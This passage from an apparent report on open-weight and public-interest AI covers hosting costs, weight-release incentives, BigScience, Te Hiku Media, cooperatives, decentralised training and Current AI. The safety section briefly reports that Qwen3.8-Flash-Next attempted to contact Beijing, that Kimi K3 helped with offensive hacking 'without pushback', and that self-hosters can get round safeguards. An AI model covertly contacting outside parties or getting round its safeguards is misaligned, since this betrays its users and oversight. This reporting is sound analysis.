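Storing each weight in half a byte would roughly halve the number of chips needed to run the largest models, usually with some loss of accuracy. But a service that many people rely on needs spare chips and staff to keep it running.

These costs are fixed, so they are hard to justify for a small organisation. Suppose a ministry has 2,000 staff, and each sends a model 46,000 tokens and receives 4,000 back every working day, 250 days a year. At DeepSeek's peak prices of $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, V4.1-Flash would cost the ministry $9,300 a year. Renting four chips to run the same model would cost 15 times as much.

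DeepSeek's design widens this difference. V4.1-Flash is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its weights for each token. It uses 8 billion of its 552 billion weights for each token it reads and 16 billion for each it writes. This saves a lot of computation, but all 552 billion weights still have to be in memory. A host with millions of customers can keep its chips busy and spread the cost of the memory across those customers, while the ministry's chips would sit idle every night.

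The ministry might still pay for its own chips to keep its documents private or to ensure nobody can withdraw the model. For most other users, a cheap hosted service is better value. High running costs are one reason an open licence does not guarantee access, as the foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* warns. No AI system has yet been recognised under the Digital Public Goods Standard, an international standard for open technology that serves development goals.

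### Why companies give weights away, and why they may stop

Moonshot had a practical reason to release the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after launching the model, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) suggests in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's servers. Other companies would supply the chips, and Moonshot would gain influence and reach users it lacked the capacity to serve.

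But those companies could also keep the income, which is a drawback for Moonshot. Under DeepSeek's MIT licence, a cloud company can charge for V4.1-Flash and owe DeepSeek nothing. Tencent offers the model in its own office and programming tools, so it can earn money from DeepSeek's work as a seller as well as an investor. Moonshot can recover some of this income by charging large users for a licence. This condition makes K3 less open, but it may also help Moonshot afford its next release.

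Ai2 depends on donors rather than sales. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years to Ai2's open models for science. That is about $30 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. It is enough to produce useful research models but far too little to build a frontier one.

A company can stop releasing weights whenever openness no longer suits it. In August Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max within days, but three months later it kept Qwen4-Max closed. It had already kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, according to Epoch AI's records. Meta became known for open models with Llama, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through its own service. Users keep the older weights, but these soon become outdated.

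Governments can interrupt the supply too. On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses this access entirely.

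Users of open models could be further behind the closed frontier than the lag at release suggests. Suppose a new open model is four months behind when it comes out. If its developer releases a model every six months, the newest one will be seven months behind on average and ten months behind just before it is replaced. With a year between releases, the figures would be ten and sixteen months. Competing open developers would shorten the wait for a newer model, but the American rule affects several of them at once.

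Chinese developers also depend on the closed models they compete with. They use distillation, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing this, and The Business Times' sources say the two companies' safeguards helped to delay the next flagship model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. Distillation may help explain how Chinese developers train such capable models with relatively little computation. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The larger of the first Apertus models, which is much weaker, took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ by a standard rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token of training text.

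Scarcity has helped users in one way, by rewarding efficiency. Z.ai responded to its delay by releasing GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says performs like models three or four times its size. Constantin notes that Alibaba designed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to work on chips that are short of memory. Those designs also help universities and hospitals that can't afford the best hardware.

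Releasing a model openly doesn't give users a say in the next one, including what it will refuse to discuss. Smith and colleagues cite users who found that DeepSeek's model would not talk about Tiananmen Square. A skilled team that notices such a refusal can retrain its copy to answer. Ai2's decisions are easier to examine than DeepSeek's, but its users don't vote on them either.

### The dispute over safety

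A company can change or switch off a closed model that it finds is dangerous, but it can't do this with weights that people have downloaded. Safeguards don't solve this problem. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared harder to trick into harmful answers than other Chinese open models, but added that people who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Kimi K3 helped government testers with offensive hacking tasks "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

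Open models are already capable enough to do harm. When a software company publishes the code for a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw before users have installed the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to reduce this risk by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. In principle this is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the skill back has to supply the missing knowledge. But the effect was small. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained on the full data solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws. The released version still solved 81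 per cent, up from 33.3 per cent for K3 three months earlier.

Defenders of open release answer that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. Smith and colleagues cite researchers who argue that many harms come from models being capable and widely available, whether or not they are open. Measured by marginal risk, K3.1 Pro's release added little, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was already public and scored 85.7 per cent on the same test. The argument's weakness is that every developer can point to the previous release, so each release looks harmless even if open models go from solving a third of the tasks to solving most of them within a few months.

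Open release also helps people find problems. Cohere could observe Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempts to contact Beijing because it could run the model in an environment Cohere controlled. Researchers outside the large companies need weights to study how models work inside, and with OLMo they can also study how training produced those inner workings. This is a strong argument for releasing models of OLMo's size, which pose little danger, but a weaker one for releasing the most capable models, because a company could give access only to selected researchers.

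The most important argument for releasing those models is that if only a few companies have advanced AI, they and their governments have the power to decide who may use it, as foreign users of Anthropic's models discovered in June 2026. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that American AI companies would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they saw them as a serious competitive threat. Some in Silicon Valley have debated banning Chinese open models (Feng (2026), *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). OpenAI's Dean Ball wrote that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopia.

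Supporters and critics of open models both point out that nobody can switch off downloaded weights. This means hospitals can rely on them, but so can criminals. How much that matters depends on what the model can do, so a single policy for all open models makes little sense.

One compromise is to delay the release of powerful open models. Open models are already about half a year behind closed ones in hacking skills, which gives software companies time to use closed models to find and fix flaws in their products before everyone has the same ability. A deliberate delay could extend that period with little effect on people who want a tutor or a translator. It would help less with biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating software.

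## BigScience and Te Hiku Media: AI built and governed by its contributors

Anyone can download an open model, but its developer decides what to train next. Two projects gave their contributors more of that power. BigScience was a group of volunteer researchers who trained a large language model, BLOOM, and released it publicly in 2022. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition from its community's recordings and restricts what outsiders may do with them.

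### BigScience and BLOOM

In late 2020, staff of the model-sharing company Hugging Face began talking to the two public bodies that own and run Jean Zay, a French supercomputer with nearly 2,700 AI chips. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the group soon decided to train a very large language model, because companies were training most such models in private. According to BigScience's own history, they applied for 5 million hours of computing in February 2021. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* values the computing grant that paid for BLOOM's final run at about €3 million.

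BLOOM has 176 billion weights and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, report that the final run used 384 chips for three and a half months, a total of 1.08 million GPU-hours. That is less than a fifth of the GPU-hours that the first version of Apertus needed, though BLOOM's chips were older. The final run produced 37 per cent of the carbon emissions from the project's computing, and experiments and testing produced the rest.

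More than 1,200 people registered, and 365 of them made a contribution that Akiki and colleagues could trace. They lived in 38 countries and divided the work among 30 groups, which covered topics from model design to law. Anyone could propose a new group. Before making a decision, a group was supposed to resolve the concerns of everyone the decision affected and everyone with relevant expertise. The groups' chairs held a call every two weeks to keep one another informed.

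Consensus is slow, and the supercomputer was available only at certain times, so the volunteers had to agree on rules for handling data while they were collecting it. Ideally, they would have agreed on the rules first. When they could not settle something in time, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to solve the problem. Two of its employees also managed the project, one of them full-time. Akiki and colleagues doubt that BigScience would have achieved as much without this help. The volunteers had a real say, but they relied on Hugging Face to meet their deadlines and on the French state for chips.

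BigScience never became a legal entity. This let employees of technology companies join as individuals without formal approval from their managers. But it also meant the project could not buy licences for data or pay its contributors, who worked on it when their jobs allowed.

Anyone may use BLOOM for free if they accept 13 restrictions on harmful uses. The licence also covers models made by adapting BLOOM or training on its answers. One restriction forbids using BLOOM to give medical advice, so the medical researchers who built on Apertus would have had trouble doing the same with BLOOM. BigScience is not a legal entity, so it is unclear who would sue a violator.

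BLOOM was competitive when it came out. With one worked example in the prompt, it matched or beat Meta's similarly sized OPT model on a set of English tests, even though much of its training text was in other languages. Its performance in smaller languages was uneven, and its translations were more useful to English speakers reading Swahili than to Swahili speakers reading English. On a scale where 100 means a perfect match with a human translation, it scored 37.4 from Swahili into English, compared with 30.4 for a specialised translation model. From English into Swahili it scored 20.5, compared with the specialised model's 26.9. Between Swahili and Yoruba it scored about 1.

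BLOOM was soon outdated. While it was training, other researchers showed that models of its size should learn from much more text. BigScience had collected only 341 billion tokens, so it repeated 25 billion of them. The larger of the two Apertus models has fewer than half as many weights as BLOOM and trained on about 40 times as much text. Today Google's Gemma 4, with about a sixth as many weights as BLOOM, is far more capable and much cheaper to run.

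BigScience's organised work ended with a workshop in May 2022, before BLOOM was released. Some participants started new projects instead of building a second BLOOM. One of these, BigCode, trained models to write software. It let programmers ask for their data to be removed from its collection, and built a tool that checks whether generated code matches someone's original. The OECD suggests that such tools could one day help to share revenue with the people whose work trained a model. However, deleting a file from the collection does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it.

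Only 24 people answered BigScience's closing survey. Nearly 70 per cent said they would join a follow-up project, but many wanted more direction and funding. Enthusiasm was enough to build one model, but keeping a model up to date takes the same effort every year.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recognition

Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes, in the far north of New Zealand. It has broadcast in te reo Māori, the Māori language, since the early 1990s. It wanted software to transcribe recordings of elders, but even after recording more elders, it did not have enough speech to train the software.

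Te Hiku therefore asked the public for help. More than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read out over 200,000 phrases, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Te Hiku already had the text of each phrase, so nobody had to transcribe the recordings. The campaign yielded more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes a person.

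NVIDIA reports that the resulting software is 92 per cent accurate for te reo Māori and 82 per cent accurate for speech that mixes it with English. If these figures count words, the software gets about one word in twelve wrong in Māori and nearly one in five in mixed speech. That is accurate enough to search an archive, but a person would need to check a transcript before publishing it. Old recordings may be harder to transcribe. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, published terms for archive recordings that include a review of how well the tools handle dialects and names no longer in use.

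Te Hiku's licence takes its name from *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku may use the donated speech only for the benefit of Māori people. Under the published licence, anyone who uploads a recording to Te Hiku's transcription service keeps guardianship of it. They can choose to let Te Hiku use the recording to improve the software, if that fits the customs attached to the material. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, says the licence covers Te Hiku's partnerships with outside organisations too.

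These terms prevent a foreign company from taking the recordings, building a Māori voice assistant and selling it back to the people who donated their voices. But a university with a harmless project also has to ask permission, and it is largely up to Te Hiku to judge what benefits Māori people. Te Hiku belongs to five iwi, so a donor from another part of the country has no ownership in the organisation that interprets the licence. The licence also does not cover Māori speech that a company finds elsewhere on the web.

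Māori speakers and learners have gained the most. Donors get better tools in their language, but no income. Besides the transcription tool, Te Hiku has made a synthetic Māori voice and Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. In 2023 the government also funded it to develop tools that would help researchers analyse climate information in Māori and English (MBIE, the New Zealand business ministry).

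Public money pays for most of this. The government awarded Te Hiku NZ$13 million in 2019 for Papa Reo, a language platform (Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). Papa Reo was the only project without a university behind it to win money from the government's data science fund. It aims to let other small Indigenous communities build their own speech tools, according to the IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* (November 2025). The grant runs for seven years from 2020, so Te Hiku will soon need another source of funding. Te Hiku's broadcasting has a separate budget, and Te Māngai Pāho, which funds Māori media, lists up to NZ$850,000 for Te Hiku's regional news.

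### The rules a commons needs

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share a pasture will ruin it. Each herder gets the whole benefit of adding an animal but bears only part of the damage, so everyone adds too many. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later studied real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had shared successfully for generations. She found that these users had decided who could use the resource and how much they could take, and had enforced the rules themselves.

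*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* applies Ostrom's work to five resources that people could hold in common: data, compute, models, energy, and shared knowledge such as tests and software tools. Compute and energy are rival, like a shared pasture, because one person's use leaves less for others. A model's weights are non-rival, but somebody has to store, document and update them, and volunteers have limited time.

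Ostrom identified eight features that long-lived commons tend to have. Four are clear membership, rules that link what people take to what they contribute, a say for those whom the rules affect, and monitoring by people who answer to the members. The others are penalties that start small and grow, cheap ways to settle disputes, a government that respects the group's right to organise, and, in large systems, smaller groups nested within bigger ones. BigScience and Te Hiku made very different choices about the most basic of these:

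| | BigScience | Te Hiku Media |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Anyone who registered | Five iwi own the organisation, and anyone could donate speech |
| **Use** | Free to everyone, with 13 restrictions | Only for the benefit of Māori people |
| **Monitoring** | Documented the model in public, but cannot see what people do with their copies | Can see requests to its own service and negotiates with partners |
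| **Sanctions** | Legal action, with no obvious body to bring it | Can refuse a partner or cut off access |

BigScience has little power over BLOOM's users because it gave away the model's weights. Te Hiku kept control of its data, so it can enforce its terms. A community that wants to protect something scarce, such as recordings of its elders, has good reason to follow Te Hiku's approach. That approach suits BLOOM less well, because BLOOM was meant to let researchers everywhere examine a large model without asking permission.

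*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* finds that penalties are the least developed part of AI commons. Most can only ignore misuse or exclude whoever is responsible. Rich companies can therefore take the most from shared models and tools while doing little to maintain them.

It also argues that commons last when they combine several resources, citing BLOOM, which brought together public compute, an open model and thorough documentation. But BigScience only borrowed the French state's supercomputer, and the volunteers had no right to use it for a successor. BigScience no longer exists as an organisation, though BLOOM's weights are still available.

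### Cooperatives and outside capital

A cooperative gives contributors stronger rights than either project did. Its members own it, share any surplus, and usually have one vote each, however much they put in. BigScience's volunteers owned nothing, and Te Hiku is a charity that does not pay out profits.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* describes data cooperatives modelled on credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers. Members pool their data, the cooperative analyses it for them, and they share the earnings. This could suit the writers whose work trains language models. By licensing their books together, a cooperative of 50,000 novelists could bargain with an AI developer in a way that a single novelist can't, and it would need little more than lawyers and a database. But such cooperatives lack the compute to train their own models.

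Cooperatives struggle to buy that compute. If a million members each contributed $100, the cooperative would have $100 million. That would cover the compute for the first version of Apertus several times over, but it is only about 0.25 per cent of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre.

Outside investors could supply more money, but a cooperative has little to offer them. Suppose it needs another $100 million for a project with a one-in-ten chance of success. An investor who put up the money would have to receive $1 billion if the project succeeded just to break even on average. Ordinary shares can rise that much, but shares in a cooperative usually keep their face value and pay limited interest. At 5 per cent a year, compounded for ten years, the investor would get back about $163 million if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, which averages about $16 million.

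The cooperative could promise investors a larger share of the surplus, but they would have reason to doubt that there would be any surplus. The members are also the customers, so they could vote to lower their own prices, and an investor with one vote among a million could not stop them. If the cooperative instead gave out votes in proportion to money contributed, this investor would have as many votes as all the members together, and the members would lose the control that made the cooperative worth forming. OpenAI's investors objected even to a cap that in some cases let them earn 100 times their stake, and a cooperative limits returns far more tightly.

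Cooperatives can borrow instead. Most of the federal loans that brought electricity to American farms after 1935 went to cooperatives that the farmers had set up. The lender could expect repayment because power lines last for decades and the customers had no other supplier. Lending to an AI cooperative is riskier, since AI chips are out of date within a few years and customers can switch to a cheaper model at any time. Running a finished model is less risky than training one, so it is a more realistic aim for the Swiss cooperative formed to serve Apertus.

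### Training on pooled chips

Contributors could also lend chips they already have instead of raising the money. But chips training a model together normally exchange huge amounts of data at every step. The internet is far too slow for this, so developers put the chips in one building with very fast connections.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a way round the problem. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using chips that contributors connected over ordinary internet links. In March 2026 they called it the largest run of its kind. Each round worked as follows:

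1. Every contributor trains its own copy of the model for 30 steps without contacting the others.
2. It works out how much each weight has changed, and keeps only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. It saves the rest to add to the next round.
3. It rounds each of these changes to 2 bits and adds 12 bits to record its position. A block then takes up 896 bits instead of 131,072, which is about 146 times smaller.
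4. Software called a validator tests the changes and selects the best contributions. Everyone downloads these, averages them and updates their copy.

Because anyone could join, the validator also had to detect cheating. It assigned each contributor data to train on, then checked whether their changes improved the model more on that data than on other text. If they didn't, the validator gave the contributor a negative score, since they had probably copied someone else's work. Honest contributors earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network.

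The result was about as good as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1 per cent on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.6 for the largest Llama 2, but did worse on several tests of common sense. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed the model in 2023 or 2024.

The gap in computing power is much wider. By the usual rule of thumb, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, and training Apertus took 13 times as many. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* implies about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, which is roughly 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take about 18 years on the network behind Covenant-72B, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the network's speed (cited in Clark 2026, *Import AI 439*).

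A shortage of chips is now a bigger obstacle than slow connections. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans to train a model with a trillion weights on the same network. If that model used all its weights for every token and was trained on as much text per weight as Covenant-72B, it would need about 190 times as much computation as Covenant-72B. A mixture of experts would need less, but the network would still have to attract far more contributors. Covenant-72B had fewer contributors than its developers expected for part of the run, so they had to extend the training schedule.

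"Anyone" also meant only those with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost about $350,000 a year to rent at $5 an hour each. *Agora* (2026) describes a run closer to the popular idea of pooled computing. In 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The model learned almost as well as one trained in a single data centre, but the run used only about a twentieth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

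Lending chips does not give contributors a say in the model either. Covenant-72B's developers chose its data and design, and contributors could only take part or leave. Contributors could be given votes in proportion to the network tokens they hold, but *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* warns that such votes tend to put the richest holders in charge. Anyone can download the finished weights for free, so the contributors' only extra benefit was their rewards.

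## Current AI: a public chatbot funded by governments, foundations and companies

Volunteers can train a model on borrowed chips, but running it also takes chips, for as long as people use it. Current AI is a nonprofit that wants to give everyone a free chatbot built from open components. Governments, charitable foundations and technology companies fund it, including some companies that sell their own AI. They have promised enough money to build such a chatbot many times over, but not nearly enough to run it for everyone.

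### Money promised and money spent

Current AI began at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Its seven "core partners" were the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) also lists eight other governments as partners: Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. Smaller companies such as Hugging Face appear as "supporters". In *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, Kahn (2025) takes this as a sign that they promised less money.

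The partners committed $400 million at the start and hoped to raise a total of $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the commitments at just over $400 million in July 2026, or about 16 per cent of the goal, so the total had barely grown in 17 months. To reach $2.5 billion by February 2030, Current AI would have needed about $50 million a month in new commitments from then on.

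Current AI has not published how much of the promised money it has received. Stanciuc reports first grants of $3.2 million to four organisations, less than 1 per cent of the commitments. The rest might not be paid. France promised €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total, but President Emmanuel Macron, who championed the project, cannot stand in the 2027 election, and his successor may have other priorities.

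### A chatbot in seven weeks

Current AI's main project, AI Potluck, is named after a meal where every guest brings a dish. It has 12 months to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source components. Ten organisations built the first version, Alpha Chat, in seven weeks.

Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, the Swiss public model. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* explains that Current AI chose it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models, which compared the origin of their data, openness, governance and ability in many languages. These criteria do not include mathematics or programming, where Apertus trails Google's free Gemma 4 by a wide margin. The choice makes sense for a project meant to show where every part came from, but a student who wants help with calculus will get better answers from a company's chatbot that is also free.

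Alpha Chat's design is a better reason to use it. It doesn't present itself as a person or try to keep people chatting. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and which tools it is using, and lets them delete all their data with one click. A company that sells advertisements has less reason to offer some of these features, because it earns more when people stay longer.

By the end of October 2026, the project had announced a second version, 0.2, in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*. It was still called an alpha, meaning software at an early stage of testing. Current AI has not published user numbers, and there seems to be no independent test of the chatbot's answers.

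AI Potluck's home page is titled *AI built and owned by the public*. Anyone may copy and change the open-source components, but Current AI and its partners run the service, and its users have no shares or votes in it.

Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, wants it to be like the World Wide Web, "available to anyone, for free". Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant to find out what is wrong with it, but speaks a language that today's AI handles badly. Apertus has been able to interpret images since July 2026, so a chatbot built on it could at least try to answer. But the farmer would need an internet connection, and someone would have to pay for the computing behind each question.

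### What it would cost to serve everyone

Martin Tisné, who founded Current AI, told Kahn in 2025 that the bottleneck for public-interest AI was data rather than computing power. Much of the data that could help cure cancer or analyse government policy isn't on the internet, and governments often hold it. He also favoured small models for particular tasks, which use less energy. His argument is plausible for a diagnostic tool that a few thousand doctors use, but less so for a free general chatbot, because each new user adds to its running costs without bringing in revenue.

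One guide to the size of that bill is the Public AI Inference Utility, which the nonprofit Public AI launched in September 2025 to let people use Apertus without installing it. The service now also hosts other public models, including Spain's ALIA. According to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025), the nonprofit allocated 115,000 GPU-hours for that first month, spread over 20 clusters of chips in at least five countries. This equals about 160 chips running nonstop all month, or an average of eight per cluster. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the middle of the range used above for Apertus, that allocation would cost about $290,000.

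Public AI compared this with the computing that consumers in a city the size of Geneva use in a month. Geneva has about 200,000 residents, so the comparison implies a little under 0.6 GPU-hours per resident each month, or about $17 a year. This is only a rough guide, and a regular user would cost more because the average includes residents who never open a chatbot.

At that rate, Current AI's money would go this far if it spent all of it on inference:

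| How Current AI uses its money | Spending per year | Chips running all year | People served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests $400 million and spends 5 per cent a year | $20 million | 900 | 1.2 million |
| Spends $400 million over five years | $80 million | 3,700 | 4.6 million |
| Raises $2.5 billion and spends it over five years | $500 million | 23,000 | 29 million |

ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Serving that many people would cost about $15.5 billion a year at the same rate, so the full $2.5 billion would last about two months.

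Serving one small country is more realistic, but still costs far more than training the model. Serving Switzerland's nine million residents would cost about $155 million a year, roughly six times the value of the computing used for the first version of Apertus. It would take about 7,200 chips, two-thirds of the Alps supercomputer. But $17 per resident is not much for a public service. Each Swiss household paid 335 francs for public broadcasting in 2026.

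A more efficient model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, would reduce the cost. At DeepSeek's prices, the ministry in the earlier example would pay less than $5 a year for each of its staff, who use the model every working day. But Current AI would then offer the public a model whose training data nobody outside DeepSeek can inspect, which would defeat much of the project's purpose.

### Donated chips and other ways to pay

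Public AI gets its computing from donors. In September 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, was first on its list of donors, which also included two smaller cloud companies, AI Singapore, and public supercomputing centres in Switzerland and Australia. Intel and Germany's Jülich supercomputing centre are now listed as partners too, and people at Amazon and Intel helped build the software that hosts the models.

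Donating computing time on chips that would otherwise sit idle costs the donor little. But the donor will want the chips back when a paying customer or a scientist needs them, as the Apertus team found on Alps.

Public AI's *Inference Partners FAQ* tells possible donors that the service will show that public AI can work "outside the orbit of big tech". This is only partly true, because although the models come from public institutions, Amazon was the leading supplier of chips. A Public AI page for volunteers says the service also used Amazon's software to log people in. Amazon could withdraw its chips without breaking any promise to the service's users.

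At first the service seems to have been short of users rather than chips. Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), the record of a volunteers' call, lists 1,534 active users, though the volunteers considered this number unreliable. Users had rated about 2,800 answers with a thumbs up or down. One volunteer said that most people she had talked to had never heard of Public AI, and that audiences at events sometimes laughed at the model.

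If September's allocation had served only 1,534 people, each would have had 75 GPU-hours, about 130 times the Geneva figure. The true amount per person was probably lower, because the two figures are from different months and software developers were also using the models. Still, much of the capacity must have been idle. Switching chips off doesn't save much money, so a public chatbot with few users is expensive per person. Serving many users is also expensive because of the total computing capacity required.

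Public AI has considered advertising and subscriptions. Advertising would be a poor fit for Alpha Chat because it would reward Current AI for keeping people online. Subscriptions could work in theory, but at $20 a month, about one in 14 users would have to subscribe to cover everyone's computing costs. That may be hard to achieve when companies offer stronger models for free.

Users can also contribute data. In a trial version that the volunteers discussed, a user could press a button to add a conversation to a public dataset and choose how to be credited and how much personal information to include. Public AI has proposed a "Plus" or "Pro" level based on such contributions. The data could help improve Apertus, especially in languages with little text online, but it would not pay for chips unless model developers gave the service money or computing in return.

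The Swiss Public Inference Utility grew out of regular calls among volunteers. Seven people joined the call in November 2025, when the group was still planning an association. Sanders and Schneier later described it as a cooperative. Its members would own the service and have votes, unlike users of Alpha Chat and Public AI. Members could also fund it without a large donor. If 10,000 members each paid $100 a year, the $1 million would keep about 46 chips running, before paying any staff. At the Geneva rate, those chips would serve about 58,000 people, so each member would cover their own use and that of almost five others.

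The cooperative's difficulty is persuading 10,000 people to pay for something they could get free elsewhere. Organisations with sensitive documents have a stronger reason to join than households, so the cooperative may do better by recruiting cantons, schools and newsrooms first.

### Backers that sell competing AI

Google sells access to Gemini, and Salesforce sells AI tools to businesses. Eleven people from the industry also publicly endorsed Current AI at its launch, including the head of the French AI developer Mistral and Fidji Simo, who was then on OpenAI's board. Their endorsements gave them no obvious power over the project, although companies that fund it might gain some.

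It is hard to tell how much power the funders have, because Current AI's launch announcement groups the backers but does not explain who appoints the board or whether any funder can veto a decision. Current AI (2025) wrote about an interim committee in May 2025 and its search for a chief executive that July. The funders had promised most of the money before the organisation had permanent leaders, so they were in a good position to set terms.

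Google has little reason to object if Current AI pays for a new dataset in Yoruba, since Google can train on it too. It has more reason to object to a free chatbot good enough to replace Gemini. Google could slow such a project down without a veto by renewing its support for datasets and declining to pay for inference.

Audits create a sharper conflict of interest. Current AI plans to fund audits of AI models, and Google's models are among those most worth auditing. If Current AI hopes for more money from Google, it may prefer to fund audits of other companies' models.

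There is no public evidence that Google or Salesforce has interfered in this way. Current AI went ahead with a chatbot, but this is only weak evidence that its corporate backers don't forbid competition, because an experimental chatbot running on Apertus poses no commercial threat to Gemini.

Bdeir answers that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so they expect no financial return. This is an important difference from OpenAI, whose investors had reason to want its profit caps removed. But a company that expects no return on its donation can still want to protect the products it sells.

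Martin Jaggi, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in EPFL's announcement that he values AI Potluck because it builds something that no single company or country owns. If Google left, the foundations and governments could continue the project. If Current AI changed course, another group could take the open components and start again. That group would still need chips to run a chatbot, so the open components protect the software better than the service.

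Having many backers can also slow decisions, depending on the voting rule. Current AI started with 15 core and country partners. If each had a veto and independently approved 95 per cent of proposals, only 46 per cent of proposals would pass. If a simple majority were enough, practically all would pass. In practice, Current AI took well over a year to start spending, but a small group of organisations then produced a working chatbot in only seven weeks.

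The Partnership on AI, an older body, has published rules for this problem. Its *Transparency and Governance* explains that the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofits. The board began with six nonprofit directors alongside representatives of Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Google, which shares a seat with DeepMind. If decisions need a majority, companies voting together on such a board can't pass anything without other support, but they can block anything. Current AI could avoid that by barring companies from voting on audits and on products that compete with theirs. OpenAI had a similar rule in 2019 for directors with a financial stake.

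Few outsiders have assessed Current AI yet. Sanders and Schneier consider a public alternative to corporate AI essential, but they have argued for one since soon after ChatGPT came out, so they are not neutral judges. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* is less hopeful about the sector, describing nonprofit AI labs as caught between increasingly wary donors and the temptation to become for-profit companies. Current AI has not yet faced that choice because so few people depend on its chatbot. If millions did, it would have to charge them, ration their use or find much larger donors, and the companies with the most spare chips are the ones it was meant to be an alternative to.

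## The European Future AI Initiative: seven countries pool a research lab

Current AI has to ask others for chips, but many European governments own supercomputers and can contribute computing time. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the support of the European Commission, the EU's executive. They want to build a nonprofit research lab that practices open science. Companies have pledged most of the money, and the governments plan to supply most of the computing.

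### What the founders have promised

Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, puts the starting funds at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, have committed €800 million of this over five years. The other €200 million or so will presumably come from public budgets.

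The rest of the plan is less certain:

| Part of the plan | Amount or date | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Private contributions | €800 million over five years | Pledged |
| Public computing | 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | The countries are "planning" to provide it |
| Legal entity | None yet | Needs approval, which the Commission promises to speed up |
| Opening of the lab | Second quarter of 2027 | Expected, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* |

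The €800 million may not all be cash. *AMD w projekcie EFAI z udziałem Polski* (DYD, 2026), a Polish news item based on information from AMD, describes it as budget and technology contributions combined. If half were chips and software, the lab would have €80 million a year to spend, enough for about 270 people at €300,000 each.

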